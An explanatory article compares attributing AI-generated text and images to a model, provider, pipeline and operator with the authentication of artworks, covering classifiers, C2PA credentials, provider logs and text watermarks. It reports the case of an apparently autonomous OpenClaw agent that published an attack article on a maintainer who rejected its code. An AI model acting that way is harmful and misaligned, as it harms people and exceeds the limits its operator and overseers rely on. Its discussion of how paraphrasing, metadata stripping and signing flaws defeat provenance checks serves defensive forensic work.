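# How to establish which AI model and process produced an output, compared with the attribution of artworks

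## What has to be attributed, and the three kinds of evidence

Attribution is a claim, at a stated level of precision, about who or what made an item. Art historians attribute paintings to artists, workshops and periods. Now that AI models generate text and images, teachers, editors, journalists and courts also have to attribute these outputs to a model, to the system around the model, and to the people who used it. This matters in practice because, as *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains, an investigator who knows only that a machine wrote a harmful text doesn't know which company to contact.

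People have been attributing artworks for far longer than AI outputs, and forgeries and court cases have shown them how their methods fail. This makes art attribution a useful standard for judging AI attribution.

### One article, seven questions

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an account named crabby-rathbun. The account replied with a link to a blog article attacking him. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model carry out tasks and publish by itself. The account's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reviewed the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog.

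"Who wrote it?" turns out to be at least seven questions, and Shambaugh could answer only some of them.

| Level of attribution | What an answer names | The article about Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI | Whether a person or a model wrote the words | Strong signs of AI prose |
| Provider | The company behind the model, such as Anthropic | Open: the operator switched between several |
| Model family | A named line of models from one developer, such as Claude Opus | Open |
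| Model version | One release within the family, such as Claude Opus 5.5 | Open |
| Pipeline | Everything besides the model that shaped the output: instructions, tools, settings, other models, later processing | OpenClaw with a settings file describing the agent's personality, by the operator's account |
| Operator | The person or organisation that ran the system | Anonymous |
| Human contribution | What people decided, wrote, changed or approved | Disputed |

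Shambaugh's odds for the last row were 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted a model by hand, with no agent involved.

An answer for one row does not give the answer for the next. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 developers. They then showed each text to leading models and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of options. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 60% of the texts, the right family for 41% and the exact version for 11%. It named the right developer for almost 100% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35% of those from the other eight developers. Of the 1,792 texts by models released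 in 2026, it identified the exact version for only one.

Closely related models are hard to tell apart, even when there are only two candidates. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ordinary responses and reached 81% accuracy in distinguishing eight model families (guessing would give 12.5%). Accuracy fell to 61–72% between pairs of models from Meta's Llama family (guessing would give 50%).

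The meaning of "family" varies between papers. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test collection for AI-written code, defines a family by its shared architecture and training philosophy. Ko and colleagues put every GPT release from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one family, so an attribution to "GPT" in their study covers models released years apart. They trained their method on the oldest of four versions in each family. It identified the correct family for 99.7% of new texts from those versions and 84.3% of texts from later ones.

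Identifying the model does not identify the pipeline or the operator. Since August 2026 Anthropic has watermarked the text of new Claude models with a signal that a matching detector can find. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that the mark sits in the model itself, so it is the same whether the text came through the chat app, a coding tool or another company's product. In a January 2026 hoax, covered by Jones (2026) in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, an anonymous "whistleblower" on Reddit accused a food delivery company of exploiting its drivers. The poster sent a journalist a photograph of an employee badge. The journalist's account in Platformer, *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, reports that Google's detector found a watermark tying the image to Google's AI. The watermark identified the provider of that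 image, but not the poster, who deleted his messaging account, or the source of the 18-page report he had also sent.

The human contribution also needs its own evidence. Desai and colleagues separate a text's prose from its ideas, since a person can give a finished argument to a model for polishing, or rewrite a model's plot in their own words. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives an everyday example, in which a press officer who drafts a release and has Claude tidy it up may send out a document with an AI mark on it.

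### How a language model produces a text

Most of these limits relate to how a model generates text. A language model processes text as numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is". Software turns the phrase into five token numbers, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Most draws here would produce "Berlin", but many words could plausibly follow "The weather today is cold and", so two runs from that phrase will soon produce different text.

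An operator can change the weights of this lottery without touching the model. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability at a setting called temperature, $T$, is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software draws the first one 73% of the time at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. Raschka stresses in a separate explanation that changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A change in word choice can therefore come from the pipeline alone.

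In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) contrast human writing with a language model's output, where the probabilities are fixed and explicit for a given text so far and only the draw is random. An examiner who runs the suspected model again on the same instructions will therefore usually not reproduce the questioned text, and this failure does not clear the model. Several models could also have written the same sentence, each with some probability, so the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is under one model than under another.

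### Closed sets, open sets and false positives

Published accuracy figures depend heavily on what the examiner already knows. In a closed-set test, the true source is certain to be among the candidates. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a closed-set classifier that matched 97.1% of texts to the correct one of five chat systems. If a sixth system had written a text, the classifier would still have assigned it to one of the five.

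In an open-set test the source may be missing from the list, so the method needs a way to answer "none of these". *Face-trace* (2026), a study of synthetic portraits, calls the closed-set assumption unrealistic because images from generators unseen in training will turn up sooner or later. The usual remedy is to score how well an item fits the known sources and reject it if the score falls below a threshold. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports a trial of this with 27 image generators, 17 known to the classifier and 10 held back. The classifier sorted images from the known generators with 95.8% accuracy, and its confidence scores worked fairly well for flagging images from the unknown ones. It did worst with fine-tuned variants, which are known models adapted by further training, because it confidently attributed their images to a related model it already knew.

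For anyone facing an accusation, the most important number is the false-positive rate, which is the share of items from other sources that a test wrongly assigns to the source in question. A detector with a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. The best current rates are much lower. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified one of 9,687 human documents as AI prose, or 0.01%. The rate rose to 0.5% on 812 news articles newer than the model, though AI may have written some of those articles.

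A false-positive rate applies to one question and one population of other sources, and it can change greatly when the question changes. In the same researchers' smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 mistook none of the fully human documents for AI prose. But when they asked it which model had written a text, it attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The false-positive rate for the question "Did Claude write this?" is therefore at least 89% when the real author is Kimi K3. Desai and colleagues consider the errors consistent with reports of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs and can pick up the other model's style.

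### The three-legged stool

Specialists in art attribution work with three kinds of evidence. One is provenance, the documented history of who made a work, when, and who has had it since. Most works lack a complete provenance, as Northern Arizona University's *Connoisseurship, Scientific Analysis, and Provenance* notes, and a large gap is a reason for suspicion.

Connoisseurship is attribution by trained judgment of style and handling. A specialist who has spent years on one artist compares the questioned picture with works that scholars already accept as the artist's.

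Technical examination is the study of materials and structure with scientific instruments. Sloggett, in *Unmasking Art Forgery*, gives the example of titanium white. If a picture contains this pigment but is attributed to someone who painted before it existed, the attribution is doubtful, unless a restorer added the pigment later.

The conservation scientist James Martin, who exposed the fake paintings sold by the Knoedler gallery in New York, compares authentication to a stool with these three kinds of evidence as its legs. Kallir (2018) reports the comparison in *Art authentication is not an exact science* and explains why no single kind is enough. Forgers invent ownership histories, distinguished collectors have owned fakes, and the right pigments for the period prove little because a forger can use them too. Martin told The Art Newspaper (2017) that forensic analysis works best in support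 of connoisseurship and historical research. Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues (2025) still list the same three kinds in *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication*, although the company that developed the framework sells AI analysis of paintings.

Specialists disagree about which kind of evidence matters most. Kallir, who compiled the catalogue of Egon Schiele's work, calls connoisseurship the glue that holds the rest together. Sloggett objects that outsiders can hardly check the personal experience on which a connoisseur relies. The philosopher John Brown says in *Connoisseurship* (2008) that all such evidence works by elimination, but that the kinds differ in force. Physical evidence can often show that an artist could not have made a work, while style shows only that the artist is unlikely to have made it. On this view, a material test is strongest when it excludes someone,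 because thousands of pictures would pass the same pigment tests.

### Matching the evidence for AI

For AI outputs, provenance corresponds to records: a provider's logs, account histories, earlier copies of a file, and signed metadata such as Content Credentials, which show what tool made or edited a file and when. Connoisseurship corresponds to the comparison of style by a person or a classifier. Technical examination corresponds to checking for watermarks and for traces in an image's pixels, and to testing the suspected model itself.

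Shambaugh used all three kinds of evidence without naming them. The account's public record showed 59 hours of continuous activity, with long posts appearing faster than a person could have researched and written them unaided. The articles had the dashes, headings and uniform tone of AI prose, while the operator's own statement had spelling mistakes and a wandering style. A small technical clue was that the agent's posts used straight apostrophes and the operator's statement used curly ones, which suggested that someone had typed the statement in a word processor and pasted it in.

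The watermark fits this scheme least well of the AI methods. Titanium white is in a painting because the painter needed white paint, whereas a provider adds a watermark so that a detector can find it. A watermark also cannot rule out a source the way a pigment can. Android Authority quotes Anthropic's explanation that its detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, and that it works poorly on short samples. A missing watermark does not prove that Claude had no part in the text. A date is often the closest equivalent to a pigment that rules out an artist. For example, a model whose training ended in October did not write an article that a library archived in August.

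### Where the comparison fails

A painting is a single physical object that ages and that an examiner can sample. A digital output can exist in many identical copies, none of them usefully the original, and the letters of a text contain no physical material that an examiner could date. Riezebos (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between the Traditional and the Digital*, tried the traditional methods on digitally painted and AI-generated pictures. All of them still applied, but provenance research proved particularly valuable, and technical analysis often yielded little. Riezebos also notes that authorship of an AI picture is spread across the model's developers, the company that runs it, the person who wrote the prompt and the makers of the training data, a difficulty that workshop paintings raise in a milder form.

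An examiner can get reliable comparison samples far more easily for an AI model still in service than for a dead painter. The painter's output is finite, and Sloggett warns that fakes accepted as the painter's work spoil every later comparison. The model can produce as many samples of certain origin as anyone will pay for, on the same subject and at the same length as the questioned item. Ko and colleagues generated 228,520 texts for their comparisons.

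Providers can also log prompts and responses, a kind of record that no painter left. Song and Shahabi base their theory on an ideal version of this record, a ledger of every prompt and response in which an examiner could look up the questioned text. In the Rathbun case, the operator switched between providers, so no single company had a complete record.

Unlike a painter's hand, identical model weights can be in many places at once, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run a copy. With the same settings, every copy draws from the same probabilities, so even a perfect test of the text could identify the model but not the host. Hosts also withdraw old versions. Once a version is offline and nobody has kept its weights, no one can generate new samples from it, and the examiner, like an art historian, has only the outputs that others saved.

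## Preserving the item and tracing its record

An examiner starts by getting the earliest available copy of the item and keeping it unchanged. Much of the evidence about an image's origin is in the file's metadata rather than in the picture, and people destroy it without noticing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as the usual ways this happens. OpenAI therefore advises people who use its checking tool to submit the original exported file where they can.

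The examiner asks whoever first made or received the item for the file itself, computes a hash of it, then sets it aside and works on a copy. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from every byte of a file. If one byte changes, the hash changes too, so anyone can later confirm that a file is the one the examiner collected. For something posted online, the examiner also saves the page, the account name and the time of posting, because the owner may delete them. The poster of the food delivery hoax, for example, deleted his messaging account.

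Text carries less evidence that can be lost, but a word processor's file may hold a creation date, an author's name and earlier drafts. Pasting the words into an email removes all of these. In Shambaugh's case, the difference between straight and curly apostrophes would have been lost if anyone had tidied the punctuation before saving the posts.

### How researchers rebuild an ownership history

Art historians photograph the back of a painting for a similar reason. Gallery labels, customs stamps and inventory numbers collect there, and a new frame or lining can hide them. A provenance researcher starts from these marks and looks for documents that explain them. Gao's *Determining Authenticity & Detecting Forgeries* lists inventories, wills, appraisals, sales records, letters and old photographs. The researcher aims to find a document for each change of hands from the artist's studio to the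 present owner.

Each document also has to describe the object being examined. If a 1936 exhibition catalogue lists a landscape 80 centimetres wide but the picture is 70 centimetres wide, the catalogue may refer to another landscape, or someone may have trimmed the canvas. Gao calls this comparison of the object with its recorded history the most basic use of provenance against forgery.

Many gaps in a painting's records are innocent, since families inherit pictures without paperwork and wars scatter owners and files. The position of a gap matters a great deal. If a painting has good records from 1950 onwards and nothing earlier, the records establish only that it existed in 1950. If the records stop in 1938 and resume in 1985, the researcher has to ask whether the picture that reappeared is the one recorded in 1938, because another could have been substituted in between.

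An unusually full history can be suspicious too. The J. Paul Getty Museum bought the Getty kouros, a marble statue of a young man, with letters tracing it back through a Swiss collection. One letter dated 1952 had a postcode that came into use about twenty years later. The false letter did not settle the statue's age, because a dealer may invent papers for a genuine but smuggled or stolen object. The museum's label gave the date as about 530 BC "or modern forgery".

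### Drewe and Myatt: false papers in real archives

John Drewe put false papers into archives that researchers trusted. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, John Myatt, an English painter who had advertised "genuine fakes" in a magazine, painted around 200 pictures in the manner of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists. Drewe sold them as originals through dealers and auction houses. The pictures were physically poor fakes, since Myatt often used household emulsion paint.

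Drewe got into the archives of the Tate and the Victoria and Albert Museum in London by posing as a scholar and donor. There he planted altered exhibition catalogues and fake documents that included Myatt's pictures. A buyer who checked the archive would then find the painting, apparently recorded decades earlier. The fraud collapsed after Drewe's former partner took some of his papers to the police. In 1999 a London court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison and Myatt to one.

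The archives did much less to stop readers from adding papers than from removing them. An examiner who relies on a record, digital or paper, therefore has reason to ask who could add to it or change it, and whether anyone would have noticed. Engineers have designed signed metadata so that examiners can answer some of these questions by calculation.

### What is in a C2PA manifest

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the open standard behind Content Credentials. The standard's basic unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, edits and any AI involvement, cryptographically linked to the file. If someone asks an AI tool for a picture of a flooded street, the tool builds the manifest and a checking program later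 tests it, roughly as follows.

1. **Assertions.** The tool writes statements about what it did. The implementation guidance from C2PA requires a list of actions in every standard manifest, and here the action is the creation of an image. The tool can add a code for the type of source. OpenAI and Google both do so, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*; IPTC is the news industry's standards body for metadata.
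2. **The hash.** The tool computes a hash of the image file and stores it as one more assertion, which ties the statements to this image and no other.
3. **The claim.** The tool gathers everything into a single record. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* gives its main fields: the name of the generating software, a reference to the signature, and a list of the assertions with a separate hash for each.
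4. **The signature.** The tool signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key.
5. **The certificate.** A certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a certain company or product.
6. **The trust list.** The checking program, or validator, looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on a list that it accepts. Without this step anyone could issue a certificate in the name of a well-known company.

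If a forger repaints part of the picture, its hash no longer matches the stored one. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches its entry in the claim. If the forger then corrects the claim, it no longer matches the signature. To produce a new signature that passes, the forger needs a private key with a trusted certificate, or needs to trick a device that holds one into signing.

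When a person opens the image in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds its own manifest and keeps the earlier one as an "ingredient". An examiner can then trace the image's history back from the latest edit, as a provenance researcher traces an artwork's history back from its present owner.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed certain statements, and that nobody has since changed those statements or the protected parts of the file. It does not prove that the statements are true. C2PA writes in its explainer that Content Credentials show only whether provenance data is well-formed, untampered with and from a signer on a known trust list, not whether it is "true". Likewise, a gallery's invoice for a fake Nicholson may be a genuine invoice. A camera can also correctly sign a photograph of a printed forgery, because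 the camera did take that photograph.

The signer is usually a company, not a person. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, and that a named individual must add a separate identity assertion to document a role in the work. Similarly, OpenAI's provenance signals contain no details of the user, the organisation or the prompt, and a positive result from its checking tool does not show how much of the content OpenAI's tools made. In terms of the seven questions, Content Credentials normally identify the provider and some of the pipeline. They often don't identify the operator or the model version, since the software named in the claim may contain several models.

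### When the signer fails

A trusted device can sign something false, as Nikon found in 2025. On 27 August, the company released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that he could make the camera sign an image it had not taken. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended its C2PA service, according to the customer notice in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued.

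The cryptography worked, but the camera put a real Nikon signature on a false statement. Similarly, in Drewe's case, a false catalogue seemed genuine because it was held in a real archive.

A validator that learns a certificate has been revoked can reject the signature, but the standard makes this check optional, out of concern for privacy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

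Their analysis covers versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and found other weaknesses that bear on attribution:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- The standard lets a tool exclude parts of a file from protection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in such a part, and the researchers changed the location in a photograph without causing an alarm.
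- Certificates expire. An image from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

C2PA says its conformance programme guarantees that products meet strict technical and security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code. The contradictory results from two certified validators support their criticism. The researchers advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence yet.

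That seems too strict when a credential is only one piece of evidence among several, but it does affect how an examiner should use one. It makes sense to run more than one validator, check separately for revocation, and save the results with the date and software version, since the same file may fail validation next year. The examiner should also confirm any important date or location from another source.

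### How often the metadata survives

More often, the file has no credentials left. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools on 21 September 2026. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again wherever the platform allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that survived were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read, which include watermarks as a backup for lost metadata.

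The researchers don't give a percentage for the stripping, and 17 files would be too few for a precise one. But the test is recent and covers four of the largest platforms under default upload settings. TikTok consistently added its own signals to the files, including Content Credentials based on its AI labels. This could cause confusion, because a file downloaded from TikTok can pass validation with a manifest that comes from TikTok rather than from the tool that made the video.

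Visible labels are a poor substitute for the file. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in that test as AI. In an earlier audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 synthetic images. This is partly because the platforms read different metadata. According to IPTC, Instagram appeared to read IPTC's own tag and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the opposite. An image with good credentials may therefore have no label.

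The label can also be fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no credentials. An examiner has to open the file and check for them.

Missing credentials are very weak evidence of an item's origin, because hardly any images have them. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the organization's crawler found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. An ordinary photograph is about as likely to lack a manifest as an AI image that has passed through a social network, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The exception is a file that comes straight from a tool known to attach credentials every time, in which case someone should be able to explain why they are missing.

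### Records that providers, operators and devices hold

When the file has lost its history, the systems that produced it may still have a record. The provider is likely to have the requests that reached its models. The operator's software may have logged the whole job, including steps that involved no model. The user's device may hold chat histories, downloads, drafts and screen recordings.

"Made with Claude" or "made with GPT" in such a record is not enough to reconstruct a pipeline. An adequate log has at least these entries:

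| Log entry | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier | A general name such as "latest" can refer to different releases in March and in June |
| System prompt | These standing instructions shape tone and content, and the user may never have seen them |
| Settings | Temperature and similar settings change the probabilities from which the software draws each word |
| Tool calls | Searches, files and programs supply material that the model did not generate, so the log needs both the request and the result |
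| Routing between models | A service may send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to another, or switch models when one is overloaded |
| Timestamps | They put the steps in order and show whether the output existed before the questioned item appeared |
| Account and human actions | They show whose credentials started the job, and whether a person edited or approved the result |

Examiners can easily overlook routing. A user may choose one model from a menu and get an answer that a second model drafted, a third checked for safety and a fourth shortened. If the log contains only the menu choice, the examiner will attribute the whole text to a model that wrote part of it.

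In the Rathbun case, no single provider had a complete record, and only the agent's log on the operator's machine would have covered every step. An examiner can check such a log against the providers' records. Providers commonly attach an identifier to each response, and if the operator kept those identifiers, the log and the providers' records should agree on the model, the time and the text.

This cross-check is important because operators control their own logs and can edit them before handing them over. A partial defence is to chain the entries together. If $e_n$ is entry number $n$ and $H$ is a hash function, the software stores with each entry the value

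$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Each entry's value in the chain depends on the one before it, so a change to entry 40 alters the value for that entry and every later one. If the operator regularly deposits the latest value with an outside party, rewriting earlier entries will produce a value that doesn't match the deposit. The chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or a step the software never logged. Cryptographic proof that a particular model ran would solve part of this problem, but few logs include it. Where no law requires a log, the operator may not have kept one.

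### Searching stored outputs for a match

A provider that keeps its outputs can look for the questioned text among them, which comes close to the ideal ledger in Song and Shahabi's theory. The simplest search compares hashes. It is fast, and the provider can store the hashes without the texts. However, it fails if even one comma has been added to the text.

Light editing calls for a comparison of short runs of words. The software breaks both texts into overlapping runs and divides the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in the two together:

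$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sentences "The river flooded the old town before dawn" and "The river flooded the old market before dawn" each contain six runs of three words. They share three runs and have nine different runs between them, so the score is 3/9, or about 0.33. One changed word lowers the score a lot in a sentence this short, but scattered corrections in a long article leave most runs intact, so the source still scores well above unrelated texts.

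A paraphrase can leave no runs. "Before sunrise, water from the river covered the historic centre" keeps the original meaning but scores zero. The provider can then use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the stored outputs whose lists are closest to that of the questioned text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues tested retrieval from a store of 15 million outputs. Their method found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts while wrongly matching 1% of human ones.

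A false match becomes more likely as the store grows, especially for commonplace texts. Chatbots have written nearly the same polite refusal of an invitation for thousands of people. A close match for a 900-word article with unusual names and figures is far stronger evidence of origin than a close match for a three-line email.

Even a perfect match shows only that the model output the text, not that it composed it. If a student pastes in an essay and asks for spelling corrections, the provider's store will then contain almost the same essay as an output. Someone could also plant another person's article in the store by asking a chatbot to repeat it, much as Drewe planted catalogues in the Tate. The examiner therefore needs the prompt, the output and the time of each. If a library archived the article on Monday and the matching output dates from Wednesday, the output is not the article's source.

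A failed search of the provider's records doesn't rule out its model. The provider may have deleted the output or agreed with a business customer never to store it, or the author may have assembled the text from several answers. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) adds that records linking content to accounts raise privacy concerns, depend on cooperation between companies in different countries, and fail when someone runs an open-source model on a private computer.

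Keeping enough records to trace any output poses a serious privacy risk, because it means storing all the conversations people have with chatbots, including those about illnesses, debts and divorces. Keeping only hashes exposes less, but an examiner can then find only exact copies. Embeddings can be used to find paraphrases, but they retain some of each passage's meaning, so a provider can't treat them as anonymous. A short retention period protects users but gives an examiner less time to request the records. For example, Verizon no longer had its location data for the night in question when investigators of the Palisades fire in Los Angeles began their inquiry, according to a footnote in ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025). An examiner who expects to need a provider's logs should immediately ask the provider to preserve them, even before deciding whether to request a copy.

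### Chatbot records in the Palisades fire case

The same complaint, by an agent of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a brush fire on 1 January 2025 that smouldered underground and flared up six days later as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. The prosecution used chatbot records as evidence about the person who had typed the prompts, so nobody needed to find out which chatbot was involved.

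ATF cited three entries. In July 2024 Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for a dystopian painting of a crowd fleeing a burning forest, and the complaint reproduces the resulting image. In November 2024 he told ChatGPT that he had burned a Bible and felt liberated. Minutes after the fire began, while he was on the phone to the emergency services, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

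The complaint does not state whether investigators took these entries from his phone or obtained them from OpenAI, but evidence outside the chat history supported two of them. He had written to a relative about burning the Bible months before he told ChatGPT, and a screen recording on his iPhone showed him typing the cigarette question. An examiner should look for independent evidence like this because it doesn't depend on one company's record being complete or one account being secure.

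The meaning of the entries was far less certain. The ATF agent took the cigarette question as an attempt to create evidence for an innocent explanation, but someone who feared that his cigarette had started the fire could also have asked it. The complaint ruled out smoking as the cause, partly because of the weather. Yet according to the defence lawyer Steven Haney, prosecutors at the retrial offered a cigarette theory that they had not used at the first trial. Paoletto (2026), in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*, quotes Haney's view that the change showed uncertainty about the cause.

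Jurors at the first trial, in June 2026, heard more of the chat history. They were told that Rinderknecht had repeatedly asked for images of a city in flames and floods, and had cursed at the chatbot when it replied that the scenes were too violent (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City*, 2026). The jury deadlocked, with ten of its twelve members favouring acquittal (Claims Journal, 2026).

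A second jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht on 20 November 2026 of destroying property by means of fire and of arson affecting property used in interstate commerce. Paoletto reports that he faces five to 40 years in prison and is due to be sentenced on 17 March. The conviction is weak evidence of how persuasive chatbot records are because, according to *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026), jurors named his own testimony as key evidence.

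## Looking for a watermark

After securing the item and its records, the examiner can check for a watermark. A watermark is a signal within the words, pixels or sound, so it survives copying and pasting, and often a screenshot, both of which would remove signed metadata.

A watermark's closest counterparts in art are a painter's signature and the hallmark on a piece of silver. Both are deliberate and can be very informative. A British hallmark can give the maker, the purity of the metal, the office that tested it and the year. But forgers copy signatures, and a genuine mark can end up on the wrong object. Salvador Dalí signed thousands of blank sheets of paper, on which a printer could later put anything. Dishonest silversmiths have cut real hallmarks out of small damaged pieces and soldered them into larger ones. Likewise, someone can imitate an AI watermark, or get a genuine one onto content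 that the model did little to create.

### A secret key and a list of favoured words

The simplest kind of text watermark, which researchers call a green list, acts when the software draws the next token.

1. The software combines the preceding token with a secret key, a number that only the provider holds.
2. A fixed formula uses the result to split the vocabulary into two halves, one favoured and one not. The split looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding token always give the same split.
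3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every favoured token and then draws as usual.
4. The token it has drawn determines the split for the next position.

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are the only plausible next words and are equally likely. If only "overcast" is in the favoured half and the bonus is 2, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. When the preceding word is different, the key may favour "grey" instead, so a reader notices no preference for either.

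To test a text, the detector uses the key to work out the split at every position and counts how many tokens fall in the favoured half. Text from any other source should score about 50%. If $g$ of $n$ tokens are favoured, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 130 of a text's 200 tokens are favoured, the count is 30 above the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{50}$, or 7.07, so $z = 30/7.07 = 4.24$. Unmarked text would score at least this high about once in 100,000 tests. This is the false-positive rate, not the probability that a person wrote the text, which also depends on the other evidence.

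A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. If the same 65% of tokens are favoured in a 50-token text, $z$ is only 2.12, which would occur by chance in about one in 60 tests. In a 400-token text, $z$ is 6, which would occur by chance in about one in a billion tests.

The calculation treats each token as an independent coin toss, which fails when a text repeats itself. A refrain that appears ten times gives ten copies of the same result. Detectors therefore score each combination of a token and the words before it only once, as *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains.

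### Marks that keep the model's probabilities

The bonus in a green list makes some words likelier than the model would have made them, which can reduce the quality of the text. Other schemes avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps its original probability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the first such scheme at OpenAI in 2022. For each candidate token $i$ with probability $p_i$, the key and the preceding words produce a number $R_i$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

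$$R_i^{1/p_i}$$

If "grey" has a probability of 0.7 and a key number of 0.5, its value is 0.37. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.3 and a key number of 0.9, its value is 0.70, so it is chosen. Across many different keys, "grey" is still chosen 70% of the time. The chosen words tend to have high key numbers, and the detector checks for this using only the text and the key. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, describes detection without the prompt or the model's probabilities as the main technical problem that the scheme solved. An examiner can therefore get a positive result from a marked passage even if nobody has disclosed the prompt or the rest of the answer.

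Because the key fully determines the sampling, a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. To avoid this drawback, providers use variants that keep some randomness.

Google's SynthID-Text, which runs in Gemini, chooses each token through a small tournament. The software first draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, for example "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "damp". It then scores them with functions based on the key. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, and the overall winner becomes the next token. Likely tokens enter the tournament more often, so they still win more often. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google compared user ratings for nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference between marked and unmarked text.

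Claude's mark, introduced in August 2026, is a version of SynthID-Text (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, including several released before August. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if an operator has changed the temperature or two related settings. An examiner who knows the exact model therefore still needs to know how the operator configured it.

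### textGrain

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to add it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and that API customers anywhere could switch it on for selected models. The watermark is off by default in the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products.

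At each step, textGrain makes several adjusted sets of the model's probabilities. The sets favour different words, but their average equals the original. A simplified example with two words and two sets shows the idea:

| | "grey" | "overcast" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| Adjusted set A | 90% | 10% |
| Adjusted set B | 30% | 70% |
| Average of A and B | 60% | 40% |

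The key selects set A or set B, and the software then makes a new random draw from that set each time, so the same question can produce different answers. A detector with the same key can check whether the text follows the favoured choices more often than expected by chance.

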